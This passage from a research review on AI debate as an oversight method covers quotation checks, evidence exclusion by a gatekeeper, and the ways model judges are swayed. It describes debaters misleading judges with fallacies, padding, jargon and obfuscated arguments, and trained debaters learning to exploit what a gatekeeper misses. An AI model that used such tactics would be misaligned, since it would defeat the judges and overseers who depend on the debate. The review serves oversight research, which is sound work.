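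This limits what developers can learn from the Chinese judges who were less affected by prejudicial information when they wrote their reasons first. Writing reasons may improve some decisions, but to find out whether it has helped a particular model judge, a developer has to compare verdicts with and without the prejudicial item, using enough fresh calls to average out random variation. That comparison can detect an influence the judge never mentions, though the developer has to know which item to remove and also remove anything else in the prompt that reveals it.

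## What debate experiments show about rules of evidence

Most debate protocols have no separate gatekeeper, but they restrict what debaters can show the judge. A typical protocol limits the length of each speech, fixes the number of rounds and checks quotations against a source. Researchers have seldom tested how each rule affects the judge's accuracy.

### Checking quotations

The best-known rule comes from the debates about short stories, where a judge who hasn't read the story can't recognise an invented passage. Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, therefore told a model judge to trust only quotations verified against the story. The debaters could quote as much as they liked, so they could have defeated the purpose of hiding the story by pasting in all of it, but the amount of quoted text stayed roughly constant during training.

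Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used a similar rule in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. In their main experiments, two copies of GPT-4-Turbo argued for different answers over three rounds, with at most 150 words per speech. The debaters put each quotation between tags. A program then searched the story for an exact match, ignoring punctuation and capitalization, and labelled the quotation as verified if it found one and unverified if it didn't.

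Checking whether a quotation is real is similar to a court considering whether the defendant really wrote a letter. But the program only labels a fake quotation and leaves it in the transcript for the judge to read, so the rule works like telling jurors to disregard something they have already heard. Khan and colleagues found that model judges sometimes believed unverified quotations anyway. The program could easily have deleted these quotations, since it had already identified them.

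The program also can't detect when a genuine quotation is misleading out of context. The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an assigned answer, wrong half the time, and the judge asks it questions. In 74% of the consultancies that human judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer. These consultants often quoted real passages and left out the ones that contradicted them. In a debate, the opponent can quote the missing passage. Federal Rule of Evidence 106 gives a party a similar right when the other side introduces only part of a document.

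| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate | Judge reads the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% | not tested |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% | 93% |

To find out what the quotations contributed, the researchers also ran debates where debaters could use only arguments, only quotations, or both. GPT-4-Turbo judged most accurately under the strictest rule, which allowed only quotations and excluded the debaters' own words, and least accurately with arguments alone. The researchers still allowed both in their main experiments because that is more natural for human readers.

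This is good evidence that excluding material can make a debate judge more accurate, but it comes from one model judge and one kind of question. The researchers chose questions that everyone with unlimited time to read the story answered the same way. A rule that allows only quotations would work less well when the answer depends on an inference that no single passage states.

### Debates on other kinds of question

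*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on nine sets of questions. In three of them, the answer came from an article that only the debaters could read, and a tool checked their quotations. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic and questions about images, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued both sides. The judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro itself and, on the text questions, three weaker models.

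Debate produced more accurate verdicts than consultancy on all three types of task. When the article was hidden, every judge except the weakest did better with debate than alone. But all four judges did best when they just read the article. When nothing was hidden, the two middling judges did little or no better with debate than alone, and debate made Gemini 1.5 Pro less accurate on the text questions.

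Even a weak judge did better with the full article than with the debaters' selections from it, as Good's theorem would lead us to expect. The quotation check partly repairs a problem that the experimenters created by hiding the article. These experiments therefore can't show whether a judge who could read everything would benefit from a gatekeeper. To find out, researchers would have to add misleading material to what the judge reads and then test the effect of removing it.

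### When a judge can check only a few claims

If a source is too long for the judge to read, a developer might let the judge check individual claims against it, but one small experiment suggests that allowing a few checks can be worse than allowing none.

The experiment used page-length descriptions of three fictional worlds and 106 questions about them. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B read the description and debated each question three times, with one copy defending the correct answer and the other a plausible wrong one. The judge was either the same model or the much smaller Llama 3 8B. It saw only the transcript, but could then ask another copy of the larger model whether the description supported particular claims. The table shows how often the dishonest debater won.

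| Checks allowed | Judge: Llama 3.3 70B | Judge: Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | not tested |

The larger judge was wrong in 6 of 318 debates with no checks and in 30 with two checks. In about 60% of the debates that it got wrong only when it could check claims, the checker had rejected a true or nearly true statement by the honest debater. For example, the judge asked whether one party had paid a penalty without dispute. The description included the payment but no dispute. The checker should have answered that the text didn't address the point, but it answered "no", which made the honest debater look unreliable.

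About 80% of the smaller judge's new mistakes came instead from checking a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest debater, then treating the confirmation as a reason to accept that debater's answer. Labeling a quotation as verified has the same weakness, because the label shows only that the words appear in the story, not that they are relevant. A trial court guards against this problem by ruling on relevance as well as authenticity.

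The larger judge was right 98% of the time without any checks, so checks could barely improve its accuracy. On harder questions, a few checks might do more good than harm. With 20 checks, the larger judge made no mistakes, but the researcher tested this in only 39 debates. The danger seems to come from checking a few claims with an unreliable checker and then trusting the results too much. Checking every quotation with a program, as Khan and colleagues did, at least keeps the judge from choosing the wrong ones to check.

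### Manipulation that breaks no rule about facts

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) studied what debaters can achieve while keeping to the facts. It used four detective stories with known culprits. In each debate, one language model accused the culprit and another accused the innocent suspect whom readers had found most suspicious. Each side described the scene, argued its case and then replied to the other. Debaters could interpret the evidence differently, but the rules barred facts from outside the story, invented facts, and new evidence in the closing speeches.

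The researchers generated one ordinary debate for each story. They then had a model rewrite one side's last two speeches using one of four techniques:

- anchoring, which rearranges information so that what comes first colours the rest
- verbosity, which makes the case longer by adding another supporting reason
- fallacies, such as a false dilemma or a distorted version of the opponent's argument
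- jargon, which makes the same points sound more expert

They made two versions of each technique for each side of each story. With the four ordinary debates, this came to 68.

Each of the 369 participants read one debate, chose a culprit, and received a 50-cent bonus if they were right. On average, manipulation shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). The honest and dishonest sides used manipulation equally often, so this figure measures its influence on verdicts rather than any loss of accuracy.

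The estimated effects of the four techniques ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity. None was statistically significant on its own, since only about 80 people were due to judge each technique. All four effects were in the same direction, and the study found no evidence that one technique worked better than another (p = 0.956).

The researchers also selected the manipulated debates for their effect. Before the human study, they showed each one to six language models and kept it only if at least one model moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away. They generated a new version of any debate that failed. The 8.6 points therefore overstate what typical jargon or padding would do. But training a debater to win involves a similar selection, so the figure may be a fair guide to what trained debaters would do. More seriously, the study used only four stories and its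 main analysis didn't allow for differences between them, so the effect on new stories is less certain than the interval suggests.

If the result holds, a rule about facts can't stop prejudice that comes from presentation. A program that checked every statement against the story would have found little to remove from these debates. Some rules do address presentation. Khan and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo favoured longer arguments even when they were worse, so they rejected speeches outside a fixed range of lengths. A program can enforce a word limit without understanding the debate, but a ban on fallacies is much harder to enforce because the gatekeeper has to decide whether an argument is fallacious or only weak, which comes close to deciding who should win.

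Warning the judge might be another remedy. The 30% of participants who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it less often than the others did (48% versus 63%). But the researchers asked about manipulation only after the verdict, and people may call a side manipulative because they have already decided against it.

Liu and colleagues also report that participants were right 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. They attribute the difference to speaking order, but the order never changed within a story, so the comparison is between two pairs of stories, and one pair may have been easier. Across both orders, participants were right only about half the time, so these debates did little to help them find the culprit.

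### How far advocacy sways model judges

In June 2026, The Irish Times reported that AI judges can be "very persuadable" (*Research raises concerns about impact on justice systems of using AI*, 2026). The story covered *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, in which Suttle and Lillis (2026) used 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland that had divided the human judges. Four models of differing ability wrote arguments for both sides. Each of 20 model judges, some of which were the same model with different reasoning settings, then read the facts, the legal question and one argument from each side.

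The researchers assigned advocates to sides at random, so a judge unaffected by the advocates' skill would have sided with each about half the time. Instead, the stronger advocate won between 58% and 71% of the time on average, depending on the judge. In each judge's most uneven pairing, the stronger advocate won between 63% and just over 90% of the time.

This doesn't show that the judges were wrong, because the cases had no agreed answer and an advocate may deserve to win for finding a better legal point. To test how much content mattered, the researchers gave an advocate a summary of the arguments from the real case and had it argue against a copy of itself without the summary. The advocate with the summary won slightly more often in all eight pairings of advocate and judge. Legal content therefore mattered somewhat, and style may explain much of the rest. A direct test of style would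 change the wording and keep the legal points the same.

Suttle and Lillis also tested speaking order more directly than the detective study could, by giving judges the same two arguments in reverse order. This changed the verdict in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the judge. Some of these changes may be due to chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro, with the larger of two reasoning budgets, gave its usual answer 92% of the time when it saw no arguments. Two runs of a judge that consistent can disagree in up to 15% of cases, so chance could explain the 11% of its verdicts that changed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its usual answer 97% of the time, so two runs should disagree in at most 6% of cases, but reversing the order changed 18% of its verdicts. Running the identical prompt twice, with the arguments included, would have measured chance variation better.

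A developer can reduce the effect of order without excluding anything by having the judge decide each debate in both orders. If the verdicts differ, the developer at least learns that this judge can't reliably settle the question.

### Questioning an earlier copy of a debater

Some misleading arguments depend on a word whose meaning changes during the debate. Suppose a debater claims that a drug is safe. When the opponent mentions side effects, the debater explains that "safe" meant that no patient died, but later argues that doctors needn't monitor patients because the drug is safe. A gatekeeper could exclude ambiguous words, but honest debaters need many of them too.

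*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes work at OpenAI in late 2019 and proposes a remedy called cross-examination. The opponent can question an earlier copy of the debater, which has no record of anything said since. In the example, the opponent asks a copy from before the objection what "safe" means, so the copy can't tailor its definition to the objection. If its answer conflicts with the debater's later explanation, the opponent can show both to the judge.

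A developer can easily question a language model from a chosen point in a debate by starting a fresh context that contains only the debate up to that point, then adding the question. A witness in court, by contrast, remembers the earlier testimony and can adjust later answers to fit it.

Nobody can reset a human debater's memory, so a version for people uses teams of two. Each debater's partner separately explains what the disputed term means, and the other team wins if it can tell which explanation came from the partner. One reader of the proposal noticed that a team expecting to lose could gamble by demanding a cross-examination, since a blind guess would be right half the time.

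Cross-examination adds evidence rather than excluding it, so it is less likely to prevent an honest debater from making their case. But it exposes only inconsistency, so it does not catch a debater who tells the same false story throughout, and it does not reduce padding or jargon. The judge also still has to read the original argument and recognise that the two answers conflict.

### Rebuttal instead of exclusion

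The main objection to excluding evidence is that the honest debater may need it to win, and the debates about short stories support this objection. Khan and colleagues found that in 67% of the debates that human judges got wrong, the honest debater had chosen quotations poorly, often leaving out a passage that would have settled the question. In 26% of these debates, the correct answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations at all. Excluding bad evidence would not have given the judges the evidence they needed.

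Exclusion can also leave a judge with a one-sided case. Suttle and Lillis asked model judges to decide cases without arguments, then showed them an unopposed argument for the opposite answer. Qwen3-32B with reasoning on changed its answer 93% of the time, while Gemini 3.1 Pro with its larger reasoning budget did so 7% of the time. If a gatekeeper wrongly removes the honest debater's main argument, a judge like Qwen3-32B will probably accept the other side's argument.

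An alternative is to admit bad evidence and let the opponent rebut it. This keeps the judge informed and needs no gatekeeper. Debate's advantage over consultancy seems to show that rebuttal works. Khan and colleagues found that making a consultant more persuasive led to worse verdicts, while making both debaters more persuasive led to better ones. Kenton and colleagues found that when the stronger model itself preferred the wrong answer, judges were much better at noticing the error if another copy of the model argued against that answer.

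But the advantage may come mostly from hearing two opposing cases rather than from hearing each side answer the other. In the main experiments by Kenton and colleagues, the debaters wrote their speeches simultaneously, so neither could answer the other in the first round. Cutting the debate from three rounds to one made no significant difference to accuracy. The model judges in the story debates also did best after one or two rounds.

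Better debaters might use the later rounds more effectively. None of these models had been trained for the task, and in 26% of the story debates that human judges got wrong, the honest debater hadn't responded adequately to the opponent, so better rebuttals could have helped.

Liu and colleagues argue that presentation can sway people even when the other side can respond. But in their experiment, they rewrote one side's speeches and left the other side's unchanged, so the opponent was still answering the original argument and had no chance to point out that the new version was padded or relied on a false dilemma. We don't yet know how much of the 8.6-point shift a good reply would remove.

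More discussion of the same evidence can also achieve only so much. In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, Ji (2026) had three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat, acting as a sceptic, an advocate and a subject expert, decide whether a set of evidence supported a claim. They first answered separately, then read each other's arguments and answered again. This was a panel of judges rather than a debate before a separate judge, but in both cases the participants can't introduce evidence that none of them has.

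The panel's second-round arguments were usually very similar to what its members had already said. Ji also tried eight sets of prompts for the three roles, and the panel got 49 of 120 test items wrong with every set. The advocate and the expert tended to make the same mistakes, so they seldom corrected each other. The study can't show whether discussion beats a single judge, because its single judge was a different model. But it suggests that rebuttal will help most when the opponent can add something new, such as the missing half of a quotation. If both debaters have already used the relevant evidence, another round is likely to repeat it.

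Discussion still helped in a separate test on one of the data sets. Panel members were right 83.6% of the time when they could read the full history of the discussion, compared with 78.8% when Ji hid it. A gatekeeper who removes arguments along with their rebuttals may lose some of this benefit.

Rebuttal can also fail because the honest debater can't find the flaw. A dishonest debater may present what researchers call an obfuscated argument, a long argument containing a mistake that neither side can locate in a reasonable time. A gatekeeper would have the same difficulty. It could exclude every argument above a certain length or complexity, but some true conclusions need long arguments.

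Exclusion therefore does the least harm when the honest debater can make the same point in a permitted form. A debater with a word limit can still use the best argument, and one who is barred from paraphrasing a source can quote it, as Nance's best-evidence principle would require. Banning a whole category, such as appeals to expert opinion, is riskier because an honest debater may have nothing else to offer. If the honest debater can supply the missing context, allowing a rebuttal is safer than excluding the evidence.

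The effect of a ban also depends on who uses the banned technique. If both debaters use jargon equally well, its effects may cancel out, and a ban will change few verdicts. If the dishonest debater relies on it more, a ban should improve accuracy. The detective study manipulated only one side at a time, so it can't show which case is more likely when both sides are trying to win.

Researchers could extend that study to compare exclusion with rebuttal. They could leave the manipulation in or have a gatekeeper remove it, and either keep the opponent's original closing speech or let the opponent write a new one in reply. They would count correct verdicts in each of the four conditions, separating debates in which the honest side used the technique from those in which the dishonest side did. If a new reply removed most of the shift in verdicts, a gatekeeper would add little for techniques of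 this kind. If accuracy fell when the gatekeeper edited the honest side's speeches, the gatekeeper would be removing things that the honest debater needed.

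## How to build a separate gatekeeper, and how it fails

A developer can build a gatekeeper for AI debates from existing parts. One such design takes objections and rulings from trial courts, a fresh context from experiments with blinded copies, and a text-deletion method from work on chatbot memory. Researchers have tested several of these parts, but apparently not the whole design.

### One disputed item, from offer to audit

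Suppose two AI debaters disagree about whether new scheduling software has shortened a hospital's waiting times. One quotes a manager's email saying that a nurse told him waits had halved. The debate's rules bar second-hand reports when the original source is available, and the hospital keeps records of its waiting times.

1. The debater offers the email, and the debate pauses before anyone replies to it.
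2. The opponent objects and names the rule that the email breaks.
3. The gatekeeper reads the email, the rule and a short argument from each side. It excludes the email and writes its reason in a log that the fact-finder never sees.
4. A program deletes the email and the objection from the transcript. It restarts both debaters from a point before the offer and tells the first debater to cite the hospital's records instead.
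5. A fact-finder in a fresh context reads the finished transcript and decides.
6. Later, an auditor gives the case to new copies of the fact-finder, some with the email and some without, and compares their verdicts.

The auditor needs many copies because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. If the fact-finder is about evenly split and the auditor runs 50 copies with the email and 50 without, chance can easily produce a difference of up to 20 percentage points. With 200 of each, that falls to about 10 points. *TRACE* (2026), a proposed scheme for making AI agents' decisions auditable, includes a metric of this type called evidence-counterfactual sensitivity.

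As in the three-group experiments, a difference shows only that the email influences verdicts, so testing whether a rule improves accuracy requires many cases with known answers. If the rule protects another interest, such as privacy, the developer can use the same cases to measure how much accuracy the rule sacrifices.

The best-tested step is giving the decision to a copy that never saw the item. In Christian and Mazor's experiments, this worked better than any instruction. Programs that check quotations are also common. For example, the debate prompts in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) let quotations be marked as verified before the judge weighs them. There is much less evidence on whether AI debaters would object to the right items, or whether the full procedure would make verdicts more accurate.

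### Four ways to assign the roles

| Arrangement | Does the fact-finder read the excluded item? | Extra model calls per ruling | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge with an instruction | Yes | None | The item may still influence the verdict |
| One model called twice | No | One | Both calls tend to make the same mistakes |
| Two different models | No | One | The models may still share some mistakes |
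| A fixed program | No | None, or one if a model first extracts the facts | It can apply only rules that someone has written out in full |

Using the same model as gatekeeper and fact-finder, in separate calls, may be enough for policy-based exclusion. To keep out a private message to a lawyer, the gatekeeper only has to recognise what kind of message it is, even if the message also persuades it. Accuracy-based exclusion is harder because an argument that misleads the model as fact-finder will probably also mislead it as gatekeeper, and so be let in. A developer who wants to keep out misleading arguments therefore needs a gatekeeper whose weaknesses differ from the fact-finder's.

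A fixed program applies its rules the same way every time, but it can do badly on new kinds of cases. *Trace2Policy* (2026) tested rules for deciding damage claims at a Chinese logistics company. On one set of cases, a model given the rules in its prompt was right 71.0% of the time and a program based on the rules was right 79.6% of the time, although engineers had also improved the program in other ways. On 139 cases with a different mix, the program scored 74.1%, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 82.7% without any rules.

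A developer can also have a model extract the facts and a program apply the rule. Researchers have tried this on hearsay.

### How accurately models rule on hearsay

Much of the evidence on how well models rule on admissibility comes from one test. *LegalBench* (2023), a collection of legal tasks for language models, includes short hearsay cases, 94 of which are used in later studies. Each case gives a disputed issue and a piece of evidence, and the model classifies the evidence as hearsay or not. The answer depends on whether there was a statement, whether it was made outside court, and whether it is offered to prove what it asserts.

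*Structured Decomposition for LLM Reasoning* (2026) contrasts two of the cases. In one, a witness testifies that her friend Susan told her Tom was in town. This is hearsay if offered to prove that Tom was in town. In the other, Arthur told Bill in English that he thought Mary had robbed the bank. This isn't hearsay if offered to prove that Arthur knew English, because the remark proves this whether or not Mary robbed the bank. A statement can also be nonverbal, as in an example from *Explainable Rule Application via Structured Prompting* (2025) where Martin smiles and nods when a police officer asks whether he punched James.

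Both papers write the rule as a formula, which in simplified form is

Hearsay = Statement ∧ OutOfCourt ∧ OfferedForItsTruth

The model decides whether each part is true, and a program combines the answers. If the ruling is wrong, a reviewer can see which part the model misjudged.

*Trace2Policy* tested three models on 64 of the hearsay cases, using the other 30 to revise a written version of the rule.

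| Model | No written rule | Rule written by hand | After one revision | After two revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.8% | 89.1% | 85.9% | 92.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.7% | 85.9% | 87.5% | 93.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 79.7% | 76.6% | 81.2% | 90.6% |

The first revision cut the models' accuracy by 36 to 50 percentage points on cases like Arthur's, where a party offers a statement for some purpose other than its truth. The second revision restored most or all of the lost accuracy. The overall averages did not show this drop, so a developer who changes a gatekeeper's rules should retest each type of item separately. With just 64 cases, the final improvement over the handwritten rule was statistically significant only for Kimi (p = 0.049).

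*Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) tested models on 47 of the 94 cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ruled correctly on 35, Claude Opus 4.7 on 39 and GPT-5.4 on 40. When Sonnet extracted the facts and a program applied the rule, the combination got 45 right, or 96%. But Simpson, Kozak and Doake's company sells the program, and they had used all 94 cases while developing it. The combination scored 90% on the full set, so it must have scored about 85% on the other 47 cases. The program helped Opus 4.7, a stronger model, less, raising its accuracy on the full set from 83% to 86%.

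Without a carefully tested rule, these 2026 models misjudged between 15% and 25% of the cases. Real rulings are harder because courts admit hearsay under many exceptions, which the test ignores. Simpson and colleagues tested exceptions separately, using an invented law on certifying spacecraft in which some exceptions had exceptions of their own. In March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 decided 61 of 68 cases correctly. The researchers ran each of the seven failed cases ten times, and the model was wrong all 70 times. By April most of these errors had disappeared, although the model's name and version hadn't changed. A developer therefore can't fix a gatekeeper's errors by asking it several times and taking the majority answer. The developer should also rerun a fixed set of test cases regularly to catch changes like this.

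The wording of an objection might also influence the ruling. *FramingQA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on differently worded questions about the same facts, such as "Is this a courts question?" and "This is not a courts question, correct?" The test included the 94 hearsay cases and questions from finance and medicine. The models averaged 52% to 61% on yes-or-no questions, and none answered every version of even one case correctly. These were open-weight models with at most 70 billion parameters, so a stronger gatekeeper may be much more consistent, and the paper doesn't report hearsay separately. Even so, asking the gatekeeper a standard question instead of the objector's own is an easy precaution. A developer could also ask the question in two opposite forms and send the item for review if the answers conflict.

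Models may also be worse at ruling during a live dispute than at classifying a written example. In *Chinese Court Simulation with LLM-Based Agent System* (2025), controlling the legality of questioning was one of the model judge's weaker skills. In one case, the human judge sent a statement back to the defendant to verify before accepting it, but the model judge failed to apply basic checks of this kind.

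Even a gatekeeper that is 90% accurate may not improve verdicts. In the earlier worked example, exclusion helped only if more than two thirds of the excluded items were weak. Suppose a gatekeeper excludes 90% of weak items and admits 90% of the others. If 10 items in every 100 are weak, it excludes nine of them and nine of the others, so half of its exclusions are mistakes. To reach two thirds, about 18 items in every 100 would have to be weak. This is a reason to rule only on items that draw an objection, provided debaters object mainly to weak ones.

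### The Active Provenance Gate

Masłowski and Chudziak (2026), in *Towards Mitigating Fabricated Consensus*, built a gate that blocks unsupported claims, but it screens a debate's output rather than what a judge reads. In their simulations, models playing a crisis committee argue about how to spend a fixed budget, and another model then writes up an agreed recommendation. The write-up may describe an agreement the committee never reached.

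The Active Provenance Gate uses a separate model to check whether the debate record supports each sentence of the write-up. The record contains the transcript, the documents that the committee retrieved and the debaters' private notes. The score, called provenance fidelity, is the fraction of sentences that the record supports. If the score is at least 0.95, the system publishes the write-up. Otherwise it sends the unsupported sentences back to the writer for another attempt. After three failures, it instead publishes a divergence report listing the unresolved claims and conflicting sources.

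A write-up with fewer than 20 sentences passes only if every sentence has support. A 20-sentence write-up can pass with one unsupported sentence, even if that sentence is the main recommendation, because the score counts all sentences equally.

In 90 simulated debates, rewriting raised the average score from 0.29 to 0.62 when the conflict was severe and from 0.18 to 0.59 when it was mild. Most write-ups still failed, so the system published divergence reports in 75% of the severe conflicts and 60% of the mild ones. In a survey of 33 people, about three quarters thought the gate's report on one deadlocked debate was more faithful to the evidence than the ordinary write-up.

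The low starting scores are partly due to the experiment's design, which gave the writer no option to say that the committee had failed to agree. The same model also assigns the scores and enforces the threshold, so the improvement may show only that the writer learned to satisfy that model. Masłowski and Chudziak acknowledge this circularity and recommend comparing the scores with human judgements.

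The gate passes a false statement if a debater made it, because it doesn't check whether the record itself is true. It also acts after the debate, too late to protect a judge who has read the transcript. But a gatekeeper that rules on evidence could use the gate's procedure. It could tell a debater exactly how an argument breaks a rule and allow up to three attempts to restate it. If all three failed, the debate would continue without the argument.

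### Excluded facts that a reader can still infer

Deleting an item doesn't remove what others have already written in response to it. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) studies this problem in chatbots that remember past conversations. In one example, a user mentions living in Paris and later wants the chatbot to forget it. Deleting the user's message and the chatbot's acknowledgement isn't enough, because later replies still reveal where the user lives.

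Ohrimenko's system, DeLLM, keeps a provenance graph that records which earlier messages the model had in its context when it wrote each reply. If the user deletes a message, the system also deletes every reply written with that message in context, then every reply written with any of those replies in context, and so on.

In a test with 100 sets of personal facts, GPT-5-nano with ordinary memory still answered 98.5% of questions about facts the user had asked it to forget. With DeLLM, it answered 2.5%, close to the 1.7% it answered when it had never been given the facts.

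Removing evidence is harder in a debate than in a chat. Each debater normally reads the whole transcript before speaking, so the graph would show every speech after the hospital email as derived from it, and removing the email would mean deleting the rest of the debate. Ohrimenko limits how much is deleted by giving the model only a few relevant earlier messages for each reply, but debaters need to see the arguments they are answering. It is therefore simpler to rule on the evidence before anyone responds to it, then restart both debaters from before it was offered.

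Another approach is to delete every passage that resembles the excluded item. Ohrimenko tried this on 20 sets of facts. One setting left 9% of the questions about forgotten facts answerable and reduced accuracy on the facts the model should have kept from 100% to 86%. A more aggressive setting deleted about as thoroughly as DeLLM, but accuracy on the facts to be kept fell to 26%. A gatekeeper that worked this way could delete much of an honest debater's case.

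The graph also can't connect facts that a person states separately. If the user says "I live in Paris" and later mentions running beside the Seine, deleting the first message leaves the second, from which a model could still infer the city. A debater could similarly reveal an excluded fact through a different piece of evidence. To check, a developer can ask a fresh model to guess the excluded fact from the cleaned transcript, then see whether it does better than a model given only the question. The comparison is necessary because some facts are easy to guess. In another of Ohrimenko's tests, models that had never seen the deleted facts still answered about a third of the questions correctly.

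How to handle a leak depends on why the evidence was excluded. If the rule protects a private message, the gatekeeper should also remove the passage that reveals it. In the hospital case, the rule is meant to keep out an unreliable report, not the claim that waits have halved. If the fact-finder reaches that conclusion from the hospital's records, the gatekeeper has worked as intended.

### When the gatekeeper's notes sway the judge

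A gatekeeper could tell the fact-finder what it checked and why, but even a true note can mislead. Shah and colleagues tested this in a further condition of their experiment on outdated citations. Instead of falsely listing a replaced standard as in force, the record stated only that no replacement was recorded, which was true. The table shows how many of the 24 outdated citations each judge caught with each wording and without the record.

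| Judge | No record | "In force" (false) | "No replacement recorded" (true) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 |

The true note did almost as much damage as the false one. The judges relied much less on the standards' titles, dates and abstracts when a short official line suggested the opposite conclusion. Shah and colleagues can't say why. The judges may have trusted the record because nothing suggested that it was incomplete, or the line may have been easier to use than two abstracts. The false note's effect persisted when the researchers randomly chose a new set of replacements to delete. Across the 36 different citations in the two sets, the share the judges caught fell by between 31 percentage points (Claude) and 81 (Gemini).

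A gatekeeper's notes could easily have the same effect. "No objection upheld" is true of an argument that nobody challenged, and "quotation verified" is true of a quotation that leaves out the next sentence. The fact-finder may read either note as an endorsement. The safest remedy is to keep the gatekeeper's reasons in a log for auditors and appeals, and give the fact-finder only the cleaned transcript. If the fact-finder needs a note, the note should also list what the gatekeeper didn't check, since a similar warning about the record undid most of the damage for three of the four judges.

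Developers could miss this problem if they test only with correct notes. When the record was complete, every judge caught at least 47 of 48 outdated citations, about as many as a program that looked up each document in the record. A better test leaves out or falsifies some notes and measures whether the fact-finder still notices the errors.

### Wrongful exclusion and appeals

A developer can guard against wrongful exclusion by admitting doubtful items, letting debaters restate a point in a permitted form, and showing them what the gatekeeper plans to remove. Ohrimenko suggests that a chatbot should show users every message it plans to delete, with an explanation, and ask them to confirm. In a debate, both sides could contest the planned deletions before the fact-finder reads anything.

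A gatekeeper can also fail because of the rule it applies. In *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (Giovannelli and Kent, 2026), debaters argued about whether free will exists before a separate adjudicator that took no side and didn't know their assigned worldviews. The debater who relied on empirical evidence did better when the adjudicator scored them only on logic, but the other debater did better with similar arguments when it scored them only on a duty-based ethical theory. This adjudicator judged arguments rather than admissibility, and the question has no agreed answer. Still, the result suggests that a gatekeeper independent of both sides can favour one through the standard it applies. Developers should test whether a small change to a rule consistently helps one side.

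An appeal should go to a different model or to a person, because the same model is likely to repeat a systematic mistake. It shouldn't go to the fact-finder, who would have to read the disputed item. If the appeal succeeds, the developer can restore the item, let the debate continue from there, and give the new transcript to another fact-finder in a fresh context. Both sides need a right to appeal, or the gatekeeper may come to favour the side that has one, as the rules in Chile encourage judges to do.

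Reviewing a random sample of the gatekeeper's rulings is a better check than reviewing only those it is unsure about, which developers might do to save money. In Ji's experiments with panels of GPT-5.5 judges, stated confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. Judges that reported confidence of 0.9 or more were right about 58% of the time, compared with 63% for those that reported between 0.6 and 0.7. A random sample also covers mistakes that neither debater appeals.

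### Items that depend on other facts

Suppose a debater offers a table of waiting times that doesn't name the hospital, and plans to prove later that it came from the right one. A gatekeeper that ruled immediately might exclude the table as irrelevant. It can instead admit the table provisionally and delete it if the debater never supplies the proof. In a jury trial, the jurors would already have seen the table, but here the fact-finder reads nothing until the debate is over. The gatekeeper can then apply Kotzen's test to the table and the proof, both separately and together.

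A program can keep track of these connections. In Giovannelli and Kent's system, each debater lists its claims and the evidence or assumptions that support them, and gives each a strength between 0 and 1. No claim can be stronger than its weakest support, so if the adjudicator's verdict weakens one assumption, the program limits the strength of every claim that depends on it.

This rule works when a claim needs all of its supports, but not when any one of them would be enough. Nance gives the example of a hundred warnings, each with a 5% chance of being heard. The rule would cap the probability that the person heard at least one at 5%, although it is over 99%. The system also leaves a fully withdrawn item out of later calculations. If a debater withdrew the proof that the table came from the right hospital, a claim based on both the table and that proof could still stand on the table alone.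 A gatekeeper's graph therefore has to record whether each claim needs all of its supports or only one.

### Shared errors

If the gatekeeper and the fact-finder make the same mistakes, the gatekeeper admits exactly the arguments that will mislead the fact-finder. Suppose that 10% of arguments would mislead the fact-finder. If a gatekeeper misses 30% of these, 3% of all arguments will get through and mislead the fact-finder. Another gatekeeper might misjudge only 10% of all arguments, but if those are the same 10%, it provides no protection. Developers should choose a gatekeeper by how well it catches the fact-finder's mistakes rather than by its overall accuracy.

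Masłowski and Chudziak may have seen an example of this. When Gemini 3 Flash both wrote the committee's recommendation and checked it, the checker approved 85.6% of unsafe compromises. When Gemini 3.1 Pro did the checking instead, it rejected 63.3% of the outputs that no honest compromise could reconcile. But Gemini 3.1 Pro is also the stronger model, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from using a different model rather than a better one.

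Using models from different developers may not keep them from making the same mistakes. *TRACE* warns that such models learn from overlapping data and make strongly correlated errors, so their agreement is weak evidence unless they also bring in new evidence that someone has checked. If a task is simple enough for an ordinary program, such as matching a quotation to its source, the program is less likely to share a model's mistakes. For other rulings, the developer can have people review a sample of cases and count how often both models miss the same problem.

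### Debaters who learn to exploit the gatekeeper

Training rewards a debater for winning, even in ways the rules didn't intend. A debater may learn to make arguments that satisfy the rules but mislead the fact-finder as much as forbidden ones would, or to raise objections that remove an opponent's good evidence. The detective-story debates by Liu and colleagues show that style can shift verdicts even when debaters follow the rules about facts.

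Besides training the debaters with the gatekeeper in place, developers can penalise failed objections and limit how many times a debater can resubmit a rejected argument. They also need to keep measuring whether exclusions improve verdicts, using questions and reviewers kept out of training. Otherwise, a fall in rule violations may mean only that the debaters have learned what the gatekeeper misses.

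### What the gatekeeper costs

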